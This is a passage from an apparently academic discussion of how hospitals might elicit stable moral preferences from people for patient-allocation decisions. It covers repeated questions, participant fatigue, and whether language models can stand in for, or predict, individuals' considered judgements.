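| **Time to deliberate** | As long as people choose to take | Enough to check the facts and revise answers | Enough to hear the case for both patients | Enough to explain choices and review inconsistencies |
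| **Unstable answers** | Count them like any others | Look for a cause, and record no ranking if the conflict remains | Accept the final answer or use an agreed tie-breaker | Keep them, together with the reasons |
| **Model verdicts** | Do not count them | Use them only if they have matched people's considered answers | Do not count them as participants' answers | Label them as predictions and test them against each person's own answers |

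Repeating questions leaves room for fewer pairs. In a session of 60 questions, a hospital could cover 60 different pairs once each, or three pairs in four versions with five repetitions of each version. Boerstler and colleagues think a single session is adequate when 80 to 90% stability is good enough or when there is reason to expect clear preferences. They recommend repeating difficult questions when the stakes are high, as in kidney allocation. A hospital could therefore ask about every pair once and repeat only those that seem close.

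Long sessions may tire people and create the errors that the hospital is trying to remove, so more repetition isn't always better. Spreading the questions over several weeks would help, but it would also give participants more time to change their minds for good reasons. A hospital that wants to measure their competence should therefore also ask for their reasons, or it may average an abandoned view with a new one.

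Bernheim and Rangel allow substitutes for a person's own choices in extreme cases. If severe dementia makes nearly all of a person's choices unreliable, they suggest using the choices of people who are otherwise similar but can still process the relevant information. Using a language model to fill the gaps when people's answers are unstable would require comparable evidence that the model follows the considered judgements of the people it stands in for, and none of the studies discussed earlier provides it.

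A close call between two patients is also very different from dementia, because the participant may understand the choice well but have no ranking. If a model picked C every time, the hospital would have a stable answer that came from the model rather than from her.

Predicting an individual's own verdicts is a more modest use, and researchers can test it. In Keswani and colleagues' study, GPT-2 did this less well than the individual networks, but GPT-2 is a very old model. A current model given a participant's previous answers and reasons might do much better. The hospital could find out by holding back some of her answers, including several on close cases, and comparing how often the model predicts them correctly with how often she gives the same answer when asked again.
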